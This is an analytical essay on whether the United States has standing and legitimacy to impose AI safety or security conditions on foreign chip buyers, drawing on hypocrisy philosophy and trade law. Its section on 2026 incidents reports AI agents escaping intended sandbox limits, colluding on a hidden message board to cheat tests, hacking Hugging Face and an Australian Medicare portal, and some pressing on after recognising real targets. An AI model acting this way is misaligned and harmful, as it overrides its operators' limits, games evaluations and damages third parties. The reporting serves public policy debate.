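| **Test** | Voluntary: CAISI agreements, Executive Order 14409, the Accord | Binding in part: large developers must follow the testing plans they publish (California now, New York from 2027) | Absent for models; binding for some chips, which a laboratory must test before export to China |
| **Report** | Absent for safety incidents | Binding: within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Absent for safety incidents; binding for certain chip shipments and uses of computing power |
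| **Restrict** | Absent as a general rule; binding when Commerce issues an order, as in June 2026 | Absent | Binding according to who uses the chips; absent as a limit based on how safely a developer trains |

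## Does a state that does not bind itself lose the right to make the demand?

The charge that Washington has no right to make safety demands rests on the idea that people who won't follow a rule have no right to demand that others follow it. Philosophers have studied this idea mostly as it applies to blame between individuals, and they disagree about it even there. Applying it to a government that controls chip sales takes further argument. It also matters who has made this charge, because many critics of American AI policy are making a different one.

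### What the critics say

The exact charge, that Washington demands AI safety duties abroad while refusing to impose them at home, is hard to find in the public debate. The nearest statement is about companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for safety's sake and urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an account of Chinese press comment by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua in response: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma is accusing companies of a double standard. He doesn't expect the slowdown to become policy, so he isn't describing a demand by the American government.

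Chinese officials complain more about who makes the rules. The Irish Times reported that China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that "exclusive small circles" in technology force countries to pick sides and serve the "digital hegemony" of a few powers. He was criticising Pax Silica, an American effort to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. In a July commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), a scholar at Fudan University argued that the United States cares most about keeping the power to set the rules. He noted that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against a UN scientific panel on AI in February. Neither complaint would go away if American developers had to obey the same rules as everyone else.

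In Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Madeline Carr, who studies the global politics of cybersecurity, challenges the assumption that global governance must start from rules written by the United States and its allies, since China already has an extensive framework. Digi24's *SUA cer reguli pentru IA* (2026), a Romanian report on the Chinese system, describes security assessments for generative AI services, a register of algorithms, and a safety framework that a national technical committee published on 14 September. The safety framework covers autonomous agents and the possible loss of control over advanced systems.

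Carr's point supports the charge in one respect, because if China asked another country to require security assessments, it could point to those its own companies must undergo. But many of the Chinese rules concern content, personal data and services offered to the public, and a technical committee's framework is usually guidance rather than law. China clearly regulates its AI companies, but these rules don't show that it holds them to the tests a frontier safety agreement would need.

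American critics mostly object that Washington does too little, at home or abroad, rather than that it demands too much of others. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that the public interest should guide AI companies' decisions and that self-regulation won't ensure this. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that development speed up without government ground rules. Ruwitch (2026), in *Who should regulate global AI?*, a report for NPR, quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who sees a "void in global leadership". Lee Tiedrich, an AI policy expert at Duke University, told Ruwitch that if the United States does not lead in developing evaluation standards, somebody else will.

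### What the administration says

The administration's stated position is close to the opposite of the one it is accused of holding. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said American representatives would legislate for the American people, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

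Kratsios had taken the same line in India in February. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he also reminded his audience that Trump had repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India in a "second tier" of buyers. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, he pressed other governments to regulate less. Under the "Carolina Principles" he promoted there, countries agree not to write entirely new regulations for AI and to confine new rules to "novel" situations, according to The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. Kratsios said China had signed, though he did not release the text.

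A government that kept to this position would avoid the double standard, because it would leave its own developers largely free and advise everyone else to do the same. But Washington requires a licence when a supplier equips a Spanish data centre to serve a Chinese tenant. Critics can fairly ask why it rejects all foreign control over its AI industry while controlling so much of what foreign data centres do. This double standard concerns sovereignty rather than testing or incident reports.

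After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, Trump also gave reporters a reason that has little to do with sovereignty. He said he would rather not cooperate more deeply on AI "because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times. An argument from sovereignty would hold whichever country was ahead, but America's lead gives other countries no reason to accept its terms.

### The argument in premises

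Written out in full, the charge about right looks like this:

1. Washington demands that other countries impose safety duties on developers of frontier models.
2. Washington does not impose those duties on its own developers.
3. No relevant difference between American and foreign developers excuses this.
4. Whoever demands of others what it refuses to do itself lacks standing to make the demand.
5. So Washington's demand is illegitimate.

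The third premise depends largely on whether foreign developers pose greater risks than American ones. Even if it is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The fourth premise establishes only a lack of standing, and the argument also requires that a demand made without standing be illegitimate.

On the public record, the argument's first premise is false, because Washington does not currently demand AI safety commitments abroad. The published export rules impose security conditions rather than safety commitments, and the Carolina Principles oppose new safety duties. Unless a bilateral agreement, such as the framework with the United Arab Emirates, contains unpublished safety terms, the argument should start with "if Washington demanded", and its conclusion is a warning about a policy Washington has not adopted.

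An accusation that the United States applies a double standard would have better factual support today if it were about security. The November rule restricts foreign data centres, but not American ones, from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

The second premise is closer to the truth but needs qualifying. When Kratsios listed American safety measures at the Security Council, he mentioned work with developers on testing, clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities, and existing law enforcement tools. None of these imposes a new duty on developers. But the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June showed that federal officials will restrict an American company when they are alarmed enough.

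State laws also bind the leading American developers, and a foreign government might reasonably care only that they are bound. But if the right to make the demand depends on what the party making it is willing to accept, state laws do little to help the administration, because it opposes laws of this type. The premise that the United States has no binding rules for its frontier developers is therefore roughly true of the federal government but not of the country as a whole.

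### Why hypocrisy might cost a critic the right to blame

The fourth premise is clearly appealing. In *Who are the global terrorists?*, Noam Chomsky applied the idea behind it to states, calling it a "moral truism" that a principle we apply to antagonists must also apply to us. Whether people apply a principle to themselves is a sound test of whether they hold it sincerely, but it is harder to explain why someone who fails that test should lose a right.

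The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up the problem in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He began with Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, who told the BBC in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether an Israeli official was in a position to condemn such attacks, without setting out to defend them. He distinguished two replies that can disqualify a critic: that the critic has done something similar or worse, and that he shares responsibility for the act he condemns, for instance because he left the other side no better option.

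The usual charge against Washington is that it does what it criticizes others for doing. The charge that it shares responsibility for what it condemns could be just as awkward. Suppose Brazil follows the Carolina Principles and writes no new AI law, and a later American administration condemns Brazil for letting a company release a dangerous model without testing it. Brazil could answer that Washington had urged it not to regulate.

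R. Jay Wallace (2010) argues that hypocritical blame is wrong because it violates the equality of persons. On his account, everyone has an interest in being protected from moral criticism. When we blame someone, we treat them as having given up that protection by doing wrong, so we owe it to them to give up our own protection for the same kind of wrong. The hypocrite exposes others to criticism while shielding himself, which treats his interests as more important than theirs.

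Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree with Wallace that equality is central but find his explanation too narrow. Private blame can be hypocritical even if the person blamed never learns of it or suffers for it. They therefore focus on the critic's dispositions to blame. On their account, a hypocrite has broken a norm and is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not herself, without a good reason for the difference.

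They argue that a person with this disposition rejects the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned. Since impartiality follows from the equality of persons, she rejects that equality too. But the right to blame others rests on the equality of persons, and a person who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right. They compare her to a son who disowns his family and so can't rely on that relationship when he returns years later to claim his inheritance.

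The last step is the easiest to doubt. Fritz and Miller make an exception for inalienable rights, because a person who denies that human beings are equal still has rights such as the right not to be tortured. The right to blame is supposed to rest on the same equality. Someone who thinks this right is also inalienable can accept that hypocritical blame is unfair and still deny that the hypocrite has lost any right. The comparison with the son doesn't settle whether the right to blame is inalienable, since an inheritance is something people can give up.

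Macalester Bell (2013) rejects the idea that hypocrisy removes the standing to blame. She points out that people also blame in mean, petty or arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that they have lost the right to blame. Blame can also teach or motivate its target, even when it comes from someone corrupt. She worries that if past wrongdoing disqualified critics, few people could blame anyone.

Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant critic may still be willing to blame herself, so she need not deny that others are her equals. The objection about past wrongdoing doesn't apply to their account either, because the account doesn't disqualify a critic who would now blame herself for the wrong. They also say that Bell confuses the good that blame can do with the right to blame. They are correct that blame can be useful even when the critic has no right to it. But Bell's point still holds for a government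 deciding whether to act on American criticism, which may care more about whether the criticism is useful.

Fritz and Miller concede in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* that philosophers seldom argue for the claim that hypocrites lack standing, although most accept it. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three recent challenges. The fourth premise of the charge therefore has respectable support, but it is still disputed, even when applied to individuals.

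### When a gap between words and deeds is hypocrisy

A government can ask others to do more than it does itself without being a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein think that hypocrites undermine their own moral authority, but they observe that a mismatch between words and actions is not enough to make someone a hypocrite, because people change their minds and suffer from weakness of will. Fritz and Miller give the example of Nina, who believes that lying is wrong and feels awful each time she lies, but keeps lying. They don't consider her a hypocrite if she blames another liar.

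A president who asked Congress for a federal testing law, lost the vote, and then urged Malaysia to pass one would be in Nina's position, but a president who had opposed the law at home would not. The fourth premise must therefore cover what a government refuses to do, not what it has tried and failed to do. The current administration's policy looks more like refusal. The administration ended the federal reporting requirement, chose voluntary testing, and set out to challenge state laws.

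On Fritz and Miller's account, a person can regain the standing to criticise others. Someone who cheated twenty years ago and never confronted what she did may criticise people who cheat today if she would now blame herself just as readily. By the same reasoning, an administration that accepted binding duties for American developers could demand them abroad, whatever its predecessors did.

Another difficulty for the charge is that companies, not the government, train the leading models, so when Washington exempts American developers it makes an exception for someone else. Fritz and Miller consider a similar case, in which a mother scolds one son and spares the other, though both are equally at fault. She is not exempting herself, but they still hold that she lacks standing, because she too rejects impartiality.

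A government might reply that it owes its own citizens special care, whereas a mother owes both sons the same. That would justify spending taxes at home before spending them abroad. It is a weaker defence of lax safety rules for American developers. Such rules favour the developers but don't obviously benefit the American public, because Americans would be among the victims if an untested American model caused a disaster.

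The philosophers' argument is also hard to extend from people to states, because it starts from the equality of persons, and states are equal mainly as a matter of law. A more modest claim avoids this problem. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that when a critic lacks standing, we have reason to think that the blame is also inaccurate or out of proportion. Similarly, a government's double standard can be evidence against its demand. If Washington insisted that Malaysian developers test every model for help with biological weapons, but required no such test of American developers, Malaysia would have grounds to suspect that the tests were unnecessary or that their real purpose was to slow competitors. Malaysia could be wrong, but its suspicion would be reasonable and would not depend on any theory about how states forfeit rights.

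### Demands and conditional offers

These arguments are about blame, which is a response to a past wrong, whereas a demand concerns what someone should do next. Some demands rest on authority, so a parent can set a child's bedtime without keeping the same one. Washington has no such authority over other countries. If it tells Malaysia to test frontier models because untested models endanger everyone, it appeals to a norm that binds both countries. The objection from hypocrisy then applies to the demand much as it would to blame.

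A conditional offer does not depend in the same way on whether the one making it follows the rule. If a smoker tells a guest not to smoke because it is bad for him, the guest can reasonably answer, "You smoke yourself." But if the smoker rents out a flat with a lease that bans smoking there, a prospective tenant who points to the landlord's cigarette has not given an objection to the term. The landlord need not think smoking is wrong; he may only want to keep the smell out of the carpets. A tenant who dislikes the term can rent elsewhere.

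If a safety condition on chips is like the lease, the fourth premise doesn't apply to it. Washington would be setting the terms on which it allows a sale, not telling Malaysia what it owes the world, and Malaysia could decline the chips. But the comparison depends on details of the lease.

A country is much less free to refuse American terms if it has few other sources of advanced chips. American export rules cover most of these chips, even those that foreign factories make with American tools. A recipient could therefore call the terms coercive. That complaint is separate from the charge of hypocrisy, because it would remain even if American developers obeyed the same terms.

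Suppose instead that the lease forbids the tenant to smoke anywhere, including at work. The landlord is then using the flat to control what the tenant does elsewhere. A licence that requires tests of models trained on the licensed chips resembles an ordinary lease. But if Malaysia can get a licence only by passing a law for all its developers, including those that use Chinese chips, that condition is more like the ban on smoking at work.

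Finally, suppose that the landlord lives in the building, says the ban is meant to keep the air on the stairs clean, and smokes there himself. As the owner, he still has the right to write the lease, but his stated reason applies to his own smoking too, and the tenant can say so. This variation matters most for safety conditions. They are usually justified on the grounds that a dangerous model could harm people far from where a company trained it, which is true of American models too. Security conditions have a narrower aim, keeping computing power from particular companies, and that aim does not obviously require limits on American users.

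So the hypocrisy objection is weak against most of what Washington now asks, but would be stronger against safety conditions. An administration could try to avoid the objection by justifying those conditions only by US interests. But it would then have to stop claiming to act for everyone's safety, which is the main reason other countries would have for welcoming the conditions.

### From standing to legitimacy

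Even if Washington lacked standing, its demand might still be legitimate. Legitimacy is the right to set terms that others have reason to accept, and it depends on more than the conduct of whoever sets them.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Such an institution should respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keep to its own procedures and professed goals. It should also have the continuing consent of democratic states and be open enough for outsiders to check what it does and contest its terms.

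If the Commerce Department, a national agency, set safety terms for chip buyers everywhere, it would be doing some of the work of a global institution. This might bring benefits, since even tests that exempted American developers could catch a dangerous model that nobody else would have examined. But if the department claimed to protect the world while leaving American developers untested, it would fall short of its stated goal. A country like Malaysia would also have had no say in the terms. Congress could fix the inconsistency by requiring tests at home, but this would not give Malaysians a voice in American export policy.

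Thomas Franck's *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) is about why states feel drawn to comply with some rules that nobody can enforce. He identifies four qualities of a rule that matter: clarity, recognised marks of authority, coherence, and a basis in accepted procedures for making rules. Coherence requires, among other things, that a rule treat like cases alike.

A safety condition could be clear and still lack legitimacy by these measures. The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP shows that American officials can write precise terms. But suppose a licence required a Malaysian company to test its models, while an American company in the next building received the same chips and tested nothing. Unless the two companies posed different risks, the requirement would not treat like cases alike. It would also rest on one country's export law, and the other side would not have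 agreed to any common procedure.

A lack of standing is therefore not enough to make a demand illegitimate. Refusing to accept a rule at home weakens a government's right to set it for others, because the refusal makes the rule less coherent and conflicts with the government's professed goal. But this is one consideration among several, and good results could outweigh it. A government with an excellent domestic record could also lack legitimacy if it imposed terms that others had no part in making.

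### The right demand from the wrong party

A demand can be correct even when the party making it has no standing to do so. In September more than 20 leaders endorsed a call by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, for mandatory, independent safety tests before developers deploy new models. The call also asked for international reporting of safety incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common way to define and report AI incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

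If Washington put the Norwegian and Finnish requests to Malaysia word for word, the case for incident reports would be the same. When a model escapes its developer's control in one country, developers elsewhere can use a report of what went wrong to avoid the same failure. Malaysia could object to being lectured and tell Washington to go first, but American conduct would not show that the reports are useless.

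Norway could make the same request without inviting that reply, since the rules it is asking for would bind its own developers too. But no leading frontier developer is Norwegian, so Norway would give up little to gain this standing. The United States would give up far more by accepting the same rules.

The distinction between standing and content also applies to Washington's accusers. A reply to Cohen, *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel’s condemnation of terrorism?*, argues that Cohen had no standing to voice his own criticism because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Someone could say the same of Chinese state media when they accuse the United States of wanting to control the rules. China did not join the Norwegian and Finnish call either. But the fact that some accusers are badly placed to criticise American policy does not make that policy more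 consistent.

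## Can differences in risk justify unequal duties?

The charge of a double standard against Washington holds only if no relevant difference between American and foreign developers justifies unequal duties. Governments often apply stricter rules to greater risks. Port officials may inspect meat from a region with an outbreak of cattle disease more closely than other meat, and few people would call that a double standard. Defenders of unequal AI duties can make similar arguments about chips that leave the country, Washington's weaker control over foreign companies, the recipients themselves, and the danger of adding more frontier developers. These arguments justify some conditions on chip exports much better than others.

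### Chips that can move

Suppose a supplier sells 5,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Virginia and 5,000 to one in Malaysia. Someone would have to smuggle the Virginia chips out of the United States to get them to a Chinese company, and the owner would be subject to American prosecution. The Malaysian chips are already abroad, so a dishonest operator could resell them, and American officials might not find out for months. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this reason for singling out Malaysia and four other countries in its November 2026 rule.

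The risk of diversion is a good reason for security conditions. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) recommends requiring buyers to get American permission before passing chips on and to report regularly on where the chips are.

The risk that chips will be diverted does not justify safety conditions. A buyer can keep its chips where it promised and still use them to train a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. Testing that model would not reveal whether any chips were missing. Location checks could help enforce a testing requirement by stopping a buyer from moving its chips beyond the testers' reach, but the requirement would need another justification.

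The risk of diversion also depends on where a chip is, but the November rule exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent. Thieves could steal chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia too. To defend the exemption, Washington has to argue that it has more control over American companies than foreign ones.

### Power over companies at home

The United States usually has more power over AI companies at home than abroad. American officials can get a court order against a company in California, search its offices and prosecute its managers. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and two models went offline within hours. Washington's main power over a company in Abu Dhabi is to refuse it more chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call this Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years. But it works slowly,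 because a company that already has enough chips can ignore the threat for a while.

They therefore suggest that large shipments go to joint ventures or subsidiaries of American companies, so that an American company is "ultimately on the hook". They admit that this would not remove the risk of misuse, because American companies see little of what their customers do with the chips.

The difference in power can support both security and safety conditions, but only as a reason to ask for proof in advance. For example, a city health inspector can enter any local restaurant but not a factory abroad, so she may reasonably require a certificate for food from the factory and none from the restaurant. If she never inspects the restaurants, though, her power to do so protects nobody, and the factory owner can fairly ask why only he has to show that his food is safe.

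Washington is in a similar position on model testing. So far it has no law requiring American developers to test their models, though it could pass one and enforce it more easily than any condition on a Malaysian company. The argument is stronger for security conditions, because American companies already need licences to send controlled chips to China and face penalties if they break the rules.

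### Recipients' institutions and ties to rivals

A recipient may also be less trustworthy than an American company, or less able to keep its promises. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both held joint military exercises with China in the two years before May 2025. They want companies that receive large numbers of chips to cut financial links with American adversaries and remove equipment made by blacklisted suppliers such as Huawei. They are less worried about investment funds in India and Southeast Asia, where they would rather see better export laws and anti-smuggling enforcement.

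Ties to a rival justify security conditions, but they don't show that a company will train its models carelessly. An Emirati company could have an excellent testing programme or none at all, whether or not it has a Chinese shareholder.

Weak institutions can justify a safety condition. If a country has no agency that can examine a frontier model or investigate an accident, an outside test may be the only check on a developer there. But a lack of expertise would be an odd reason to impose outside tests on Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests leading American models. The November list would be a poor guide to which countries need outside tests, since the Bureau chose its five countries for their risk of diversion, not their ability to supervise AI.

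A condition based on weak institutions should also end when the institutions improve. If Thailand set up a competent testing agency and still had to send every model to an American laboratory, the original justification would be gone.

### Limiting the number of developers

The last argument is that a danger is easier to manage in a few places than in many, so a supplier may refuse to help it spread. This argument does not depend on foreign developers being worse than American ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar idea. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now, while the other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections to prove it. In return, the treaty commits its members to negotiate towards disarmament.

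A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is then:

Five developers: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Ten developers: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Keeping out five newcomers roughly halves the risk, even though they would have been as careful as everyone else. This can support a security condition that denies chips to particular buyers, or a safety condition that limits how much computation a buyer may use for training.

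Chip exports could create new frontier developers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated in May 2025 that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalent chips over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. They considered tens of thousands of chips a manageable risk, including the 18,000 that the Saudi company Humain was due to buy first. They mainly wanted to keep frontier development under American control, not to reduce accidents. They also noted that a frontier developer needs more than chips, and that many of the importing countries are short of skilled researchers.

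The calculation changes if the incumbents are more dangerous than the newcomers. Suppose the five incumbents each keep their 1% chance of an accident, but the newcomers have less capable models and only a 0.1% chance each. The chance of at least one accident among all ten is then 5.4%. Excluding all the newcomers lowers it to 4.9%, while letting them in and halving the risk at each incumbent lowers it to 3.0%.

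These figures are invented, but critics of American policy believe the second case is closer to the truth. They argue that the most capable models are in American laboratories, so much of the hazard is there too, and that a government worried about accidents should begin at home. Several incidents in 2026 strengthened this argument.

### What American developers' agents did in 2026

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway and began running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They eventually ran code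 on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and took a limited amount of private data.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the tests, and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

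OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Its security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. In late May, one of its teams had already seen agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. So a large, well-funded American developer had evidence of the danger for weeks before acting on it.

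The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of them hit the same company. The earliest incidents dated from April. The rate was low, about one run in 23,500, but developers carry out so many runs that even a low rate can produce several incidents.

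Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it probably matters less to the three organisations.

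Government testing carried the same hazard. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by models in July to compromise real people and organisations. Mythos 5 made 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the attempts should not count as 19 separate incidents.

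The Australian case is the most relevant to the dispute over unequal duties, because an American developer's agent broke into a foreign government's system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not inform Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

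Australian officials were slow too. They didn't read the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Even so, it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By November, Australia had decided to require AI companies to report such incidents and to let others evaluate their models. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties.

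These incidents weaken the argument for limiting the number of developers, which depends on the supplier already managing the danger. American developers were managing it only partly, and mostly without federal duties. The incidents also weaken the claim that Washington's power over its own companies makes up for the absence of rules, because that power did not get Australia a prompt warning. They do not affect the argument about diversion, because no chips were moved.

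OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and published what they found, while a developer that never looked would have nothing to report. No comparable review of Chinese or Emirati developers exists, so the incidents do not show that American laboratories are more careless than foreign ones. OpenAI also expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If it is right, spreading the means to train such models would create more places where similar incidents could happen. The incidents therefore support duties on American developers, but they do not show that recipients should have none.

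### A test from trade law

Trade law offers a way to judge when a country may restrict foreigners in the name of a common good. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, generally forbids export quotas and restrictive export licences. Article XX(g) makes an exception for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, but only if a country applies them together with restrictions on its own production or consumption. The WTO's Appellate Body has called this a requirement of even-handedness.

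The requirement makes it harder to disguise protectionism as conservation. If a country says it must save a mineral for future generations but limits only foreign buyers, its own factories can keep using up the mineral, which is evidence that conservation is not the real aim. An AI safety condition that exempted American developers would raise the same suspicion.

Two disputes over Chinese exports show how the test works. In *China–Raw Materials*, which ended in 2012, the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged limits on several industrial materials, including an export quota on a type of bauxite used in heat-resistant products. China defended the quota as a conservation measure, but the defence failed because China could not show that it was also restricting domestic production or consumption.

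*China–Rare Earths*, decided in 2014, was a harder case. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected to China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, but this time China also had limits on mining and production at home. Those limits reduced the supply for everyone, while the quotas further restricted foreigners alone. The panel that first heard the case found that the quotas served China's industrial policy rather than conservation. The Appellate Body upheld the result. It said that domestic restrictions must be real, and although it did not require foreign and domestic users to bear equal burdens, it found it hard to imagine a measure passing if it weighed much more heavily on foreigners.

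The United States brought both complaints, so it has already argued that an exporter that claims to protect a common good must accept limits itself.

Even a country that does restrict its own side can fail at a later stage. Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in nets. American boats already had to fit their nets with devices that let turtles escape, so the ban met the requirement of even-handedness. It failed because of how Washington applied it:

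- Washington required other governments to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their own conditions. It even refused shrimp from boats that used the approved devices if their country had no such programme.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained.
- It gave countries in the Caribbean region three years to adapt and others only four months.

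Washington then agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and pursued negotiations with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised policy and lost in 2001. An exporter can therefore set conditions on other countries' conduct, provided it lets them reach the same result in another way.

None of this settles whether a particular condition on chips would be lawful. Chips are not an exhaustible natural resource, and Washington would more naturally defend a safety condition under the paragraph of Article XX on protecting human life and health, which does not mention domestic restrictions. It could also invoke Article XXI, which allows a country to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country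 decides for itself when this applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and other panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. Washington appealed the 2022 rulings, but the Appellate Body had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings did not take effect.

However, Article XXI does fit security conditions, since a country that denies weapons material to an enemy need not deny it to its own army. The even-handedness test suits safety conditions, because a dangerous model does much the same harm whichever country's company is responsible, as does overuse of a mineral.

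### Three conditions put to the test

**Chip-location checks.** One way to carry out such a check is to have a trusted server send a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that no other device holds. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The check does not show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could still be renting it remotely.

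Washington could require these checks of recipients alone. It already restricts its own side for the same purpose by forbidding American owners to send the chips to China without a licence. A chip in Virginia is also further from China, which makes it harder to divert. Unequal treatment is harder to defend for two data centres in Malaysia, one American and one Malaysian, because both are equally far from China. Washington could require checks at both, or let the Malaysian company qualify for the American company's treatment by showing that its controls work equally well.

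Suppose a licence requires a Malaysian developer to have an independent laboratory test each model before release to see whether it can help someone make biological weapons. Federal law doesn't require American developers to run the same test, so there is no matching domestic restriction, just as there was none in *China–Raw Materials*.

Washington might point to its voluntary testing agreements, but companies can leave those, so they are hard to call a real restriction. It might also point to California's law, which requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. If that were enough at home, Washington should accept the same requirement from Malaysia.

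So the United States could not fairly ask only recipients to test. A federal testing duty would remove that objection, and the foreign duty would not have to be identical. A country without its own testing agency might use an outside laboratory, while Britain might use its own institute. Both duties would need to cover more than release, though, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Requiring every recipient to run hacking tests, without also requiring secure places to run them, could cause the accidents that the tests were meant to prevent.

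Suppose Washington lets recipients buy chips only if they promise not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. If the purpose is to prevent accidents with very capable models, a cap on recipients alone would leave the leading American developers free to train the largest ones. Capping American training at 10^30 operations, ten thousand times higher, would not help much if no developer was likely to get there soon, because after *China–Rare Earths* a domestic limit that restricts nobody would not count as real.

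The case for an unequal cap is stronger if the purpose is to keep the number of frontier developers small. Even then, Washington would have to restrict its own developers in a way that reduced the danger. For example, it might forbid them to train above 10^26 operations until an outside body had checked their safeguards, while keeping recipients below that level for a fixed period. A recipient that met the same safeguard requirements should then be able to exceed the cap too, because otherwise the cap would protect the incumbents' lead as much as anyone's safety.

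A cap meant to keep advanced models from China's armed forces is a security condition, so Washington could impose it on Chinese companies alone. That reason would not justify capping a Brazilian company with no link to China.

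## Do unequal demands fail in practice?

An unfair condition can still work. A Brazilian company that needs American chips badly enough may accept a training cap it resents, and may even keep to it. Critics of American policy doubt that such compliance would last. Nobody has tested whether states behave that way over AI, but the history of nuclear weapons and several survey experiments bear on the question.

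A demand can fail because the recipient refuses it. Malaysia, for example, might turn down the licence and buy Chinese chips. A recipient can also sign and then do as little as possible, perhaps by running the required tests carelessly or leaving an accident out of its reports. Even if the recipient complies, a neighbour may shelter evaders, or allies may decline to join in penalties. Careless compliance is harder to detect than refusal, and a lack of outside support may go unnoticed until Washington needs help with enforcement.

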